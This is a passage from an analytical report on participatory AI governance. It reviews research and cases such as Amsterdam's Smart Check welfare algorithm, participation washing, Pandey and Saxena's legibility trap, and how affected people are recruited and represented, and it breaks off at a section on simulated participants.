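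SGH is more independent of the offender than any of the British schemes, and the people harmed had much more influence on how it works. Yet the ministry funds it, has a large say in what evidence is enough, and signs every settlement. In September 2026 the ministry also decided how many parents' cases the foundation should finish each month. Designing a scheme gave Dutch parents a better way to explain what they had lost, but no control over the budget, the rules of proof or the timetable, which the two sides argued about when the schedule slipped. According to 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), the minister told parliament in October that the 2027 target was still under pressure because objections and claims for additional damage were both progressing slowly.

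## Formal participation and the power to decide

Most official participation processes give people less influence than Dutch parents had over their compensation scheme. Public bodies and companies usually ask for comments on systems they are already building or buying.

At a workshop, staff or researchers spend a few hours with people a system might affect. A panel brings the same people back several times. At a public hearing, residents speak before elected representatives vote. An advisory board has permanent members, who may also raise subjects they weren't asked about. In an impact assessment, an organisation records whom a system could harm and how it will reduce the risk, sometimes after talking to those people. The welfare claimant who received the wrongful £3,000 demand could contribute to all of these, but the office could still keep matching records by name.

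### What people get to decide

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examines 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and draws on interviews with 12 of their authors. It compares why each project involved people, what was open for discussion, who took part and how. It also judges how much control people had, on a scale that resembles a shorter version of Arnstein's ladder. A team consults people when it asks for their preferences, and includes them when it invites them to discuss options it has already drawn up. It collaborates with people when they help to create the options. People own a project when they decide both how it will run and what it produces.

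Most of the projects only consulted.

| What the project did | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Involved people in designing the user interface | 80 |
| Left it to project leaders to choose who took part | 74 |
| Collected preferences or values, for example through surveys and interviews | 68 |
| Worked with the same people more than once | 18 |
| Let people help to set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
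| Let people influence the model, such as its inputs or the threshold for a decision | 8 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |
| Let people rule out AI | 0 |

If the welfare office ran a typical project of this kind, the claimant might help reword the debt letter, but she would have no influence over which records count as a match. She would probably attend only once.

Many of the researchers had wanted to offer more. Those in companies had to fit participation around targets set by senior management, while academics needed to publish quickly and worried about funding. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, warning that token involvement can reinforce existing inequalities of power and displace a more serious process.

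Some teams replaced affected people with policymakers, their own colleagues or a model trained on people's stated preferences. In one project on allocating resources, people's priorities changed during the exercise. They first thought about what they wanted nearby, then began to wonder whether poverty mattered more. A model trained on their first answers would have been out of date by the end.

The sample came from computing conferences, so it may not represent what public bodies or community groups do. This also partly explains the zero in the last row, because a team that people had persuaded to abandon AI at the outset would have had no AI system to write a paper about. The other figures are more informative, because teams that let people influence the model could still appear in the sample.

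### Participation washing

Birhane and colleagues distinguish three purposes of participation in AI: making an algorithm perform better, improving the process of designing it, and letting a community explore together what it wants. Claimants could help the welfare office improve its algorithm by pointing out that relatives at one address often share a name. They could help improve the design process by showing at which stage an error does the most damage. Both would be useful to the office even if claimants gained nothing. Exploring together what they want has much less value unless claimants can reach a conclusion the office didn't plan for, such as doing without the software.

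Birhane and colleagues also distinguish participation from inclusion, since a person can belong to a group without voting, writing or acting in it. Some writers count people as participants merely because a company has collected their social media posts to train a model. Birhane and colleagues link this usage to surveillance and privacy violations.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing" and describe three forms of participation. The first is work, such as labelling pictures, correcting a system's mistakes or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People often do this work without knowing that they are helping to train a model, and usually without pay. The second is consultation, in which experts hold a short series of meetings and then leave. Some cities require such meetings before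 they approve a building project, but developers can hold them without acting on anything residents say. The third is justice, a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

An organisation engages in participation washing when it uses the language of justice to describe work or consultation. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and offer to pay those who contribute. They also propose a public database of failed participatory projects, so that designers can learn from them. They doubt that a company can practise participation as justice while it makes money by selling one product in many different places.

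Their paper is an argument illustrated with examples, and counts by Delgado and colleagues later gave that argument some numerical support. But a long and friendly partnership doesn't necessarily give participants power. A company could meet the same advisers every month for ten years, pay them well and ignore them whenever they disagreed with it.

### The legibility trap

Participation can fail even when officials want to listen, as many do. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, blame the way institutions document it. They draw on James Scott's account of legibility, in which states simplify complicated lives into records that officials can administer. A public body that has to account for its consultation needs something it can count or file, such as attendance figures, coded comments or a compliance report. Officials usually choose those categories before anyone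 has spoken. "The letter is confusing" fits into a list of comments more easily than "You have no right to treat poverty as evidence against us."

Pandey and Saxena call the result the "legibility trap". They expect it wherever an institution can account only for what it has recorded, the institution fixes the categories in advance, and the objections that would most limit its power fall outside those categories. A more skilful facilitator won't help under those conditions.

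The two researchers tested the idea on 22 documents about three American systems: eight from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, seven from Detroit and seven from Oakland. The documents include contracts, ordinances, evaluations and reports of meetings, with at least one document per system in which community members argued their own position. Both researchers coded every document using five categories. The table shows how the categories apply to a passage from Allegheny County's FAQ, which describes community engagement as a priority throughout the project and mentions six meetings.

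| Category | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether community members appear through quotation, paraphrase or statistics, or not at all | The county describes its own work; no family appears |
| Input language | The words for what people contributed, such as "feedback", "opposition" or "refusal" | "Priority", and a number of meetings |
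| Decision language | The reasons given for a decision | None here; elsewhere in the document, accuracy |
| Structural position | Where in the document people's views appear | A prominent place, but only for the process |
| Absence markers | Points people made elsewhere that the document omits | No record of what anyone said |

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool to score a family's risk when somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect. According to the county, three of six meetings gathered feedback from "key external stakeholders". The participants named in its process evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No document shows a parent taking part. The meetings also covered whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county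 already had.

Separate research with affected families had recorded a more basic objection, that the tool treated poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county considered this objection. An external ethical review focused on accuracy, and concluded that not using the most accurate measure of risk would itself raise ethical issues. But accuracy was an incomplete test, since another study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often they were referred for investigation. Staff using their own judgement reduced it to 9%.

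Opponents of police facial recognition in Detroit were able to speak at a city council meeting. The police had signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without consulting the public or getting the council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that Petty had described an injustice, and that the council treated it as one preference to weigh against another.

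In 2021 the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. It has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council can approve in a closed session. Petty predicted that the police would use repeated extensions to get around the rule. After years of campaigning she described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena suggest that asking people to testify again and again without giving them a real answer is itself a harm, because it wears down their belief that they can address those in power at all. Robert Williams's settlement later set enforceable limits on how Detroit's police use facial recognition matches.

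Oakland's residents gained more influence than those in Allegheny County, where the county could hold its meetings and then report on them as it liked. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, Oakland set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. A later ordinance makes it illegal for the city to acquire surveillance technology until the council has considered the commission's recommendation and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs.

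The commission still struggled to do its job. It had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to get information out of city departments. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice went to court, alleging that the police and the City Attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested. Oakland's ordinance also has an exception for exigent circumstances.

Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions. The power to refuse was in the law before any particular dispute began, the commission was independent of the police, the police had to justify the technology, and they had to report on it every year. However, the commission only makes recommendations. The elected council holds the binding power to refuse, so residents gained only a guaranteed hearing before the decision.

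This interpretive study covers three cases chosen for their differences, so it can't show how common the trap is. The researchers settled coding disagreements through discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed. Official documents may also differ from what happened. For example, a parent could have attended a meeting in Allegheny without appearing in any record. The exchange between Petty and Tate comes from a public radio station's report, so it is weaker evidence about how official records change what people say.

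The theory is also hard to disprove, because Pandey and Saxena count Oakland's success as a partial escape from the trap and its failures as the trap reappearing. They do say the theory would be refuted by a case in which a well-designed participatory process made a public AI system answerable to a community without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed.

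### Following a complaint through a ledger

If poor records are part of the problem, better ones might help. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger", a shared log in a format that software can check. It would connect what people contribute to later changes in a system. Mushkani illustrates it with a workshop where residents use an image generator to picture a new waterfront promenade. They notice that the pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The complaint would then go through five steps:

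1. A facilitator acting as the community's "steward" records the instruction the residents typed, their reason for objecting, and the terms on which they agreed to share it, including payment.
2. Developers change the system so that its pictures must show ramps and continuous paths. They add an influence link, which connects the change to the complaint.
3. They attach a replayable test, consisting of fixed instructions and a scoring guide that the residents wrote. The new version passes, and the organisation switches it on.
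4. Some time later, an update fails the same test. The steward issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation until the developers fix the fault and the system passes again.
5. The residents whose test caught the fault receive "participation credits", which the organisation can convert into payment without publishing their names.

The replayable test is the most useful part of the design because it keeps the residents' objection in effect after they have left. In an ordinary project, the workshop would have ended long before the update, and the paths could have gone missing again without anyone noticing.

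Mushkani also checked the published documents of four urban AI projects, at least three of which he had worked on. None fully explained how particular contributions had led to particular changes, and none gave complete terms for consent and privacy. Only one stated its terms of payment. These findings show a gap in record-keeping, but they don't show that the ledger would fill it. Mushkani has tested whether sample entries fit the format, but no public body has yet used the ledger in a working system.

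The voucher also binds only organisations that have agreed to obey it, for example through a purchasing contract. If the welfare office had not signed such an agreement, it could ignore a steward's recorded request to pause the matching.

Pandey and Saxena would expect a more detailed log to filter people's views in more detail. The wheelchair complaint suits the ledger because a better picture would satisfy it. Suppose instead that a resident objects to using generated pictures at all, because they make the plans look open when the city has already chosen a developer. The steward could record her objection, but the software developers would have no change to link to it and no test that the next version could pass. Mushkani acknowledges that organisations might concentrate on filling in the ledger's fields instead of sharing power, and calls for independent oversight of the quality of participation.

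On the other hand, a journalist or a judge could use a recorded but unanswered objection as evidence that the organisation knew about the problem and did nothing. Pandey and Saxena themselves want agencies to publish the demands they receive not to deploy a system. A ledger's rules could require agencies to give a reasoned reply to every such demand, and could let a steward pause a system for reasons other than a failed test.

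Better records are therefore likely to loosen the trap only if someone outside the organisation can act on them, and likely to deepen it otherwise, so the voucher matters more than the log. Mushkani puts more weight on outside authority in his later thesis, *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026). He proposes that cities prohibit some uses of AI outright, give residents routes of recourse and periodically re-approve AI systems.

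### An objection that Amsterdam understood

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests that an institution can record an objection and still proceed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, based on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Caseworkers decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to make that choice more accurately. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and learned from 3,400 earlier investigations.

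The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an official advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a website where the city publishes research, the council had three objections. It considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It found processing so much personal data to catch a few irregularities disproportionate, because it estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

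Officials removed age and some other characteristics, took more care to show that they were using data responsibly, and then carried on. The project manager for the pilot later said that the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Another page on openresearch.amsterdam describes the council's advice as "valuable input".

In May 2022 the first version proved almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team adjusted the training data until the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, just before the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the algorithm in a pilot.

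The journalists and the city disagree about the results. The journalists report that Smart Check flagged more people than intended, was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones, and was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city says that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Both agree that the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project for that reason in November 2023. The city roughly estimated the project's cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

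The city credits the Participation Council with a "crucial role". The council changed the algorithm and identified the risk that ended the project. But officials continued for 20 months after the council told them to stop, and they gave up after a disappointing pilot and a critical report from an outside expert, Hans de Zwart. There is little sign that the council's advice was decisive.

A veto in 2022 would have had a drawback too, because the city might never have checked its caseworkers' decisions for bias. It first tested them while developing Smart Check and found that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, replied that her group had always said the existing system discriminated. The city could have tested its caseworkers without building an algorithm.

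Smart Check only partly fits the theory of the legibility trap. The Participation Council's demand to stop was clear, and the city published it, but the council had no authority to enforce it. The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, listed under *Researchworthiness*, is closer to what Pandey and Saxena describe. It lists three completed impact assessments and still describes the model as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. It doesn't mention the council's objections, although it was last edited in September 2025.

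Amsterdam gave residents more influence over another system, a vehicle that scans streets with cameras and AI. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes three stages: a survey of 862 people, a focus group of about 40, and a panel of 15 that included critics of the technology. The city set aside €30,000, and its contract terms required the supplier to allow for people's input. Staff recorded concerns word for word and either showed how each had influenced the design or explained why it hadn't. As a result, the city changed how long it kept data, how the vehicle looked, and where and when it scanned.

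Participants also asked whether the vehicle should exist, and the team let them discuss it, but the project went ahead. ECNL, a non-profit law centre, helped to create the method the city was testing, so its favourable account needs independent confirmation. If it is accurate, careful consultation can change a good deal about a system without any legal power behind it. In this case, though, the city still decided whether to have the vehicle.

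### Replacing "I agree"

Companies rarely give their customers even an advisory council. Customers must accept the terms of service in full or not use the service. *Terms-we-Serve-with* (2022) calls agreeing to such terms perhaps the most falsely given form of consent. In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova and Ma (2023) develop an alternative with five elements. They explored it in a workshop with a South African start-up whose AI helps people report gender-based violence.

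The first element would be an agreement that users and the company write together. For a reporting service, they might settle who can read a report and when the company may pass it to the police. The second is friction, meaning designers bring disagreements into the open and work through them, even if this makes the product less smooth. The third is a way to refuse, for example by opting out of the AI and dealing with a person. The fourth is a complaints process supported by open-source tools, so people don't have to rely on the company's own form.

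The last element, disclosure-centred mediation, comes from medical law. When something goes wrong, the company would disclose it, acknowledge the harm and take responsibility. If a woman's report had reached the wrong person, the company would tell her and explain what happened, so she would not have to prove it.

An agreement of this kind could give users rights that a court will enforce, which workshops don't. But the company has to offer it, and a start-up that depends on survivors' trust has more reason to do so than a large platform whose users have no alternative. One exploratory workshop can't show whether many companies would accept such terms. The agreement also does little for people who never use the product, such as the welfare claimant, who has no contract with the firm that supplied the matching software.

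### Models made for every purpose

In most of these examples, people knew what the system was for. A foundation model is a large model that a company trains once and others adapt for many uses, from medical notes to customer service. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) explains that this makes participation harder because, without a particular setting, it is difficult to say who will be affected or what could go wrong. There is therefore no obvious group to invite and little specific for them to discuss. The company that trains the model also makes the main decisions, far from where people experience the results.

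The number of people involved adds to the problem. Delgado and colleagues point out that enormous numbers of people already "participate" in large models in the thin sense that developers use their data. Developers can consult a few dozen people about one feature, but it's unclear how those people's views could govern a model's overall purpose or the data it learns from. Sloane and colleagues also see an economic obstacle. A general product is profitable because each new use costs the company little, but serious participation costs money every time the product enters a new setting.

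The 2024 paper proposes moving participation closer to actual use. People in one field, such as clinical care or journalism, could agree on shared data, tests and rules for adapting general models, and the people affected by a particular application could then shape it. A hospital's patients can say much more about a tool that summarises their records than about a general-purpose model.

Research in Montréal illustrates the effort involved. Over two years, Mushkani and his collaborators worked with 30 community organisations to define what makes a public space inclusive. They collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used them to adapt a general image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. At a later workshop, residents made 2,100 judgements about the results. They preferred the adapted version in 700 cases and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100.

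Residents had a modest influence on how the model depicted their city, but no say over the images its developer had originally trained it on or over the next version. Local participation can therefore reduce the harm a general model does in one place, but faults in the underlying model may reappear in every other product built on it.

### What makes a say binding

Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, three months before city councillors formally endorsed the end of Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the decision to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention the algorithm. A year later the city created a replacement, and its rules are a good example of how extensive an advisory role can be without including the power to decide.

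Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the new Advisory Council has between six and twelve members. The city's executive appoints the members and their chair. The executive must give the council timely information and expressly weigh advice that arrives on time, normally within six weeks of a request, but it may ignore late advice. City staff take the minutes and draft the advice according to the council's wishes. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. This rule is meant to give other people a turn, but it also excludes those who had learned how to question an algorithm. Another change, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam in verband met een wijziging* (2025), admits people whom the executive considers to have relevant experience or expertise.

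The new council may give advice at the planning stage even if no one asks for it, which should help. By the time the Participation Council saw Smart Check, the city had been working on it for about two years, and officials had a project to defend. Objections are easiest to act on before a public body has signed a contract or trained a model. Oakland's rule guarantees the chance to object that early, because the city must consult before it buys. In Amsterdam, that chance still depends on officials telling the council about their plans early enough.

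Even early advice can be ignored unless somebody has the power to refuse a system. Giving a small appointed body a veto is hard to justify in every case, since its members may not represent everyone affected and voters can't remove them. A system they block might have helped other people. One compromise is to let affected people suspend a system until elected representatives vote on it in public. Under that rule, Amsterdam's city councillors would have debated Smart Check in spring 2022, when the Participation Council objected, instead of hearing about it a year later. They might still have approved it, but they would have had to give their reasons.

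A right to refuse is of little use to people who can't find out what they are refusing. Oakland's nine commissioners had legal backing but no staff to pursue documents. Amsterdam's new council gets its staff support from the administration it is supposed to scrutinise. An independent budget would let its members hire their own lawyer or data scientist, and a legal right to see contracts and test results would give those experts something to examine. Pandey and Saxena consider an organisation of their own, established before bargaining began, the main reason the Scandinavian unions that first bargained over technology could participate meaningfully.

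The authority must also reply to the advice it receives. Amsterdam must expressly weigh advice, but it can do so entirely in private. In Venlo, another Dutch city, the executive has eight weeks after receiving advice to tell the advisory council what it has decided, according to Gemeenteraad Venlo's *Technische vragen en antwoorden GroenLinks Inspraakverordening adviesraad sociaal domein* (2025). This deadline requires officials to reply, but they can meet it with a single sentence. The duty would be much stronger if they had to give reasons and if missing the deadline had consequences. For example, a welfare office might have to keep its matching software switched off until it had replied in writing to each of the claimants' objections, and a claimant could ask a court to enforce that.

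## Who is invited and who speaks for the harmed

A duty to answer claimants' objections helps only the claimants who get to raise them. Suppose the welfare office must negotiate with "affected people" before it restarts the matching software that wrongly matched 50,000 of them with other people. The office can't negotiate with all 50,000, so somebody has to assemble a smaller group.

### From 50,000 people to a panel of twelve

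The office starts by defining the harm. If it counts only wrongful debts, it leaves out anyone whose payments it stopped for a month and then restored.

The organisation then has to find the people who were harmed. It knows which claimants appealed and won, but its records may still list those who paid without objecting as having hidden their wages. It writes to the addresses on file, so it misses tenants who have since been evicted and may have lost the most.

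The people harmed receive their invitation from the office that accused them. Some will worry that replying could trigger another check, and others will struggle to read the letter or won't be free on a weekday afternoon. Keeping people involved is even harder. Those with small children, irregular shifts or poor health miss the second meeting, and anyone who felt humiliated at the first has little reason to return. After a year, the twelve remaining members probably have more time and confidence than most of the people they represent, even if the office acted in good faith.

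Roberts and Zheng (2022), in *Datafication Dehumanisation and Participation*, argue that avoiding tokenism in international development will require new monitoring tools that trace how much each group participates at every stage of a project. The welfare office could publish how many people it wrote to, how many replied, how many attended and how many were still there when the panel agreed the rules. Publishing these figures wouldn't bring back the people who dropped out, but would make it harder to present twelve people's views as those of 50,000.

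### Who gets recruited

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants. They chose the projects for variety, so their counts describe only these projects. A project could recruit several groups.

| Group recruited | Projects (of 37) |
|---|---|
| People who use the system | 24 |
| People who create or label data | 23 |
| Collaborators | 17 |
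| People the system makes decisions about | 14 |
| Clients | 9 |
| Regulators and others involved in governance | 6 |

A caseworker who reads risk scores belongs in the first row and the claimant in the fourth. Some teams explained why they had left people out. One team building a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients because they were harder to involve and less directly connected to the tool.

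Researchers started recruitment in 24 of the 37 projects, and participants started it in only five. Teams most often recruited through organisations (22 projects) or public channels (17), which included social media, radio, village loudspeakers and posters at bus stops. Ten used personal networks. In 20 projects, the published account didn't explain how the team had recruited one or more of the groups.

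Kim and colleagues also approached ten researchers with experience of such projects and interviewed five. All five relied heavily on people they already knew. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a collaboration. Another said organisations within a researcher's network are more likely to agree but tend to share the same interests, so her team often wrote to strangers instead.

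One interviewee left a relevant group out of a study because ethics approval and other formalities might have added years to it. The interviewee regretted this and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is true if researchers use the sample to find problems they hadn't thought of. But if a welfare office spoke to three volunteers and then announced that claimants supported its plans, the other claimants would be worse off than if it had asked nobody.

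Researchers rarely publish their failed attempts to involve communities. Kim and colleagues want them to record refusals and unanswered invitations. Such records could show which communities are missing and why. An unanswered invitation is hard to interpret, since a charity may distrust the university or be busy. Kim and colleagues can't tell which is more common, because they interviewed researchers but no community groups.

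### People with an indirect stake

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) calls people secondary stakeholders if they affect a system and are affected by it but have no formal relationship to it. In the welfare case, one would be the other woman with the claimant's name, whose wages ended up in the claimant's file. An invitation to everyone who received a debt letter would not reach her.

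Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, whom they found through professional chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and forums for online moderators. They adapted Arnstein's ladder into three rungs, each of which requires the ones below it: enough information to decide whether to take part, a real chance to agree or refuse, and the ability to influence what happens.

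Three typical figures emerged from the interviews. The first is the reluctant data contributor. A volunteer who moderates an online community knew that companies were training language models on its discussions, but her only way to object was to leave. A paid moderator saw sample material before she accepted her job, but the work then exposed her to gruesome videos of the war in her home country. By contrast, a mental health specialist who labelled therapy sessions had an employer who let her exchange a distressing session for another without giving up the job.

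The second figure is the activist, often a former data worker. One stopped labelling images when a task with photographs of border crossings made her ask what the data was for. The third is the well-intentioned practitioner, who can explain a study to the people in a workshop but not to everyone whose writing is in a training set. One researcher wrote articles for the public out of duty but doubted that they reached the people whose data she used.

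The interviews show why consent gets harder as the number of people grows, but 12 volunteers who already moved in circles concerned with AI can't represent everyone whose data a company collects. The category of "stakeholders" is also broad enough to include researchers and developers, so an organisation could invite more stakeholders and still invite only professionals.

### What a go-between adds

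Officials and researchers who can't find affected people often turn to an organisation that can. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 current and former staff of non-profits, international bodies and government agencies about 14 AI projects meant to serve the public. The team contacted 50 organisations, and 14 responded.

Besides passing on invitations, the staff addressed participants' fears and challenged technical claims. In a project in India that sent health information to mothers by phone, women were afraid to give their numbers because of earlier scams, and local staff had to win their trust first. In Chile, a government employee questioned a student team's accuracy figure of more than 90%, suspecting that the model had just learned the quirks of its training data.

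Only two of the 14 projects produced a tool that anyone used. In one of the others, a technology company offered a grant, received several ideas from an international organisation and picked one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of work by a student team, which published its model, but the organisation never used it. Another organisation wanted a language model that Indigenous people would use. Its university partner got publications, but the community didn't adopt the model.

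In both successful projects, the organisation started from a need of its own and helped choose the solution. One of the resulting tools was a simple statistical model that ordinary staff could run. These projects support the interviewees' request that researchers come to them before deciding what to build, though two cases can't prove that this approach works.

When projects fell short, staff often lowered their expectations and valued the lessons or the publicity. An organisation that will soon need another grant has good reason to take this view. A farmer or refugee who was expecting help might disagree, but Lin and colleagues interviewed only staff.

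Individuals can also act as go-betweens. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes World Wide Dishes, a project to record food that online data ignores or misrepresents, especially in Africa. "Community ambassadors" collected contributions from their home regions. By the end of April 2024, the dataset held 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. Nobody's income depended on the result, so the project is a limited guide to work with people who have lost their benefits, but it recorded the ambassadors' work in unusual detail.

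The ambassadors helped the project gain people's trust. A Nigerian ambassador had spent more than six years organising free AI classes in Lagos, and she believed this reassured people that the project wouldn't exploit them. An Egyptian ambassador got few contributions from social media posts and had to approach people one by one.

Ambassadors also removed obstacles that the organisers had missed. They reported that people could read the translated consent form but not understand it, so the team wrote a short version. Contributors asked to use WhatsApp, so the organisers dropped their plan to rely on mailing lists. Ambassadors also knew which groups were missing. The Nigerian ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three major ethnic groups, had contributed little, and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website.

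However, the project also shows how a few people can end up representing many. On one version of its public leaderboard, the Philippines had 33 dishes from a single contributor and Algeria had 85 from four. Restrictions on mobile networks kept people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from using the website, so an ambassador filled in the form for them. This was better than leaving them out, but it meant the record contained the ambassador's understanding of their answers.

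Hall and colleagues based their account on the written and recorded reflections of nine organisers, all of whom had also been ambassadors. Contributors appear mainly through what ambassadors remembered them saying. A contributor who felt pressured by a friend to help would probably not have told that friend.

### When the go-between takes over

A proxy speaks in place of the people affected, as service providers and a judge did for families at Allegheny County's meetings. According to Dencik's *‘Rescuing’ data justice* (2025), digital and human rights organisations have dominated European debates about data and AI policy, often at the expense of community groups. These organisations have also tended to put privacy and free expression ahead of problems such as racism and poverty. For example, a privacy lawyer might argue well that the welfare office holds too much data about a claimant but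 never mention that the claimant couldn't pay her rent.

A process without proxies would exclude young children, people in hiding and anyone too frightened or ill to attend. Amsterdam's Top400 case offers a compromise, since an advisory group guided the organisations while its members stayed out of public view. People need to be able to instruct their representative, correct a mistaken account of their views and choose someone else. The panel's rules could also require a charity speaking for claimants to disclose how many of them it had consulted, what they disagreed about and who funds the charity.

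### Disagreement among the people harmed

Three people with wrongful debts may want different things. The first wants the office to check dates of birth as well as names. The second wants it to stop matching records, because she objects to being treated as a suspect. The third had a debt of £80, which the office cancelled after one phone call. She doesn't consider herself a victim and is glad someone checks for fraud.

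The wording of an invitation can decide which of them comes. "Help us improve our data matching" will put off the second woman, and a meeting for "victims of the debt scandal" will put off the third. *From access and transparency to refusal* (2023) presents refusal as a way to renegotiate relations with powerful states and companies, so someone who declines a workshop on improving the software may be objecting to it. The office could find out whether she is by offering people a way to object without attending.

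The third woman shouldn't have to call herself a victim to get her £80 back. Her opinion of the matching also counts, because the office will check her records again. She has a much weaker claim to decide what the office owes a woman who lost her home.

Averaging can hide such differences. Suppose 100 claimants rate a revised system from 1 to 5, and 60 give it a 4 while 40 give it a 1. The average is 2.8, near the middle of the scale, although nobody gave a neutral rating. If the office instead reports that most people approve, it leaves out how strongly the other 40 object.

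The simplest alternative is a minority report, in which members who disagree with a panel's recommendation set out their reasons next to it. A larger group could use Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's short statements. The software groups participants who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which they all accept. For example, claimants who want the matching repaired and those who want it ended might agree that payments should continue during an investigation.

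The question of who is invited also arises in machine learning. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how individual people would label a comment, so that its user can choose a "jury" with a particular mix of backgrounds. When practitioners chose more diverse juries, 14% of the system's classifications changed. The method keeps minority views in the data, but whoever picks the jury can still leave them out of the decision.

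World Wide Dishes avoided having to decide which version of a dish was authentic by linking 101 dishes to more than one region and accepting that ingredients varied. A welfare office can similarly let people choose different remedies, so that one person meets an official and another just takes the money, but it has to make a single decision about whether to keep using the software.

Carefully recording people's views may burden those who supply them. *Numbers will not save us* (2021) warns that data activism can make communities responsible for documenting harm that the state already knows about, and can mute their voices. It draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's idea of agonistic pluralism, which accepts conflict between legitimate opponents as a permanent part of democracy. If claimants have already told the office that its software makes mistakes, another survey may only delay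 an answer.

### Where speaking is dangerous

All of these methods assume that people can safely say what they think. Akbari (2024), in *The politics of data justice*, objects that work on data justice has concentrated on participatory solutions and hardly discussed what they would mean under authoritarian rule. This work also tends to treat people as free individuals whose capacity to decide is unaffected by the systems that record and classify them. In Akbari's view, many participatory approaches offer a choice between "exit" and "voice", the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organisation and complaining to it.

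Under an authoritarian government, people may be unable to leave a system or to object to it safely. They can't leave if they need a digital identity to buy food or see a doctor. If they complain at a public consultation, the police can use the attendance list to identify critics. A ledger that links each objection to the person who made it would make this even easier.

People can organise without the state. *Spatial|Data Justice* (Akbari, 2019) proposes participation in "small data" projects as a form of resistance, particularly in undemocratic countries, and uses the mapping of Iran's morality police as its case. A shared map of patrols can help people avoid being stopped, but it can't compensate those already arrested, and contributors may be at risk if the authorities identify them.

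Migrants can face a similar problem in a democracy. An asylum seeker whose documents are wrongly marked as suspicious by software has no vote, can't withdraw from the system without abandoning her claim, and can't object without criticising the authority that decides whether she may stay. Even her representative may have conflicting interests, because an international agency may negotiate for refugees while also collecting their data. Lin and colleagues interviewed a data science manager at an international organisation who objected strongly to companies that wanted to try out products on refugees. This may well protect refugees, but someone else is still making the decision for them.

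Participation might be safer if it were anonymous and run by an independent body that shared nothing with the police or the immigration service. For people still living under an authoritarian government, the safest forum may be a court or inquiry abroad, which can hear exiles but may be unable to enforce its findings in that country.

Akbari doesn't think better procedures are enough, because turning people into data helps to dehumanise them, and the language of privacy, data protection and digital harm doesn't capture this. Among other things, Akbari suggests turning digital literacy into the kind of liberating education that the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire advocated. This could help people understand and resist what a system does to them, but an asylum seeker whose file is wrong would still need somebody to correct it.

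### Simulated participants

Researchers can use a language model to imitate affected people who are hard to find, expensive to involve or at risk if they speak. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a single mother on benefits who has been wrongly told she owes £3,000, and asks it to answer a survey or interview as she would.

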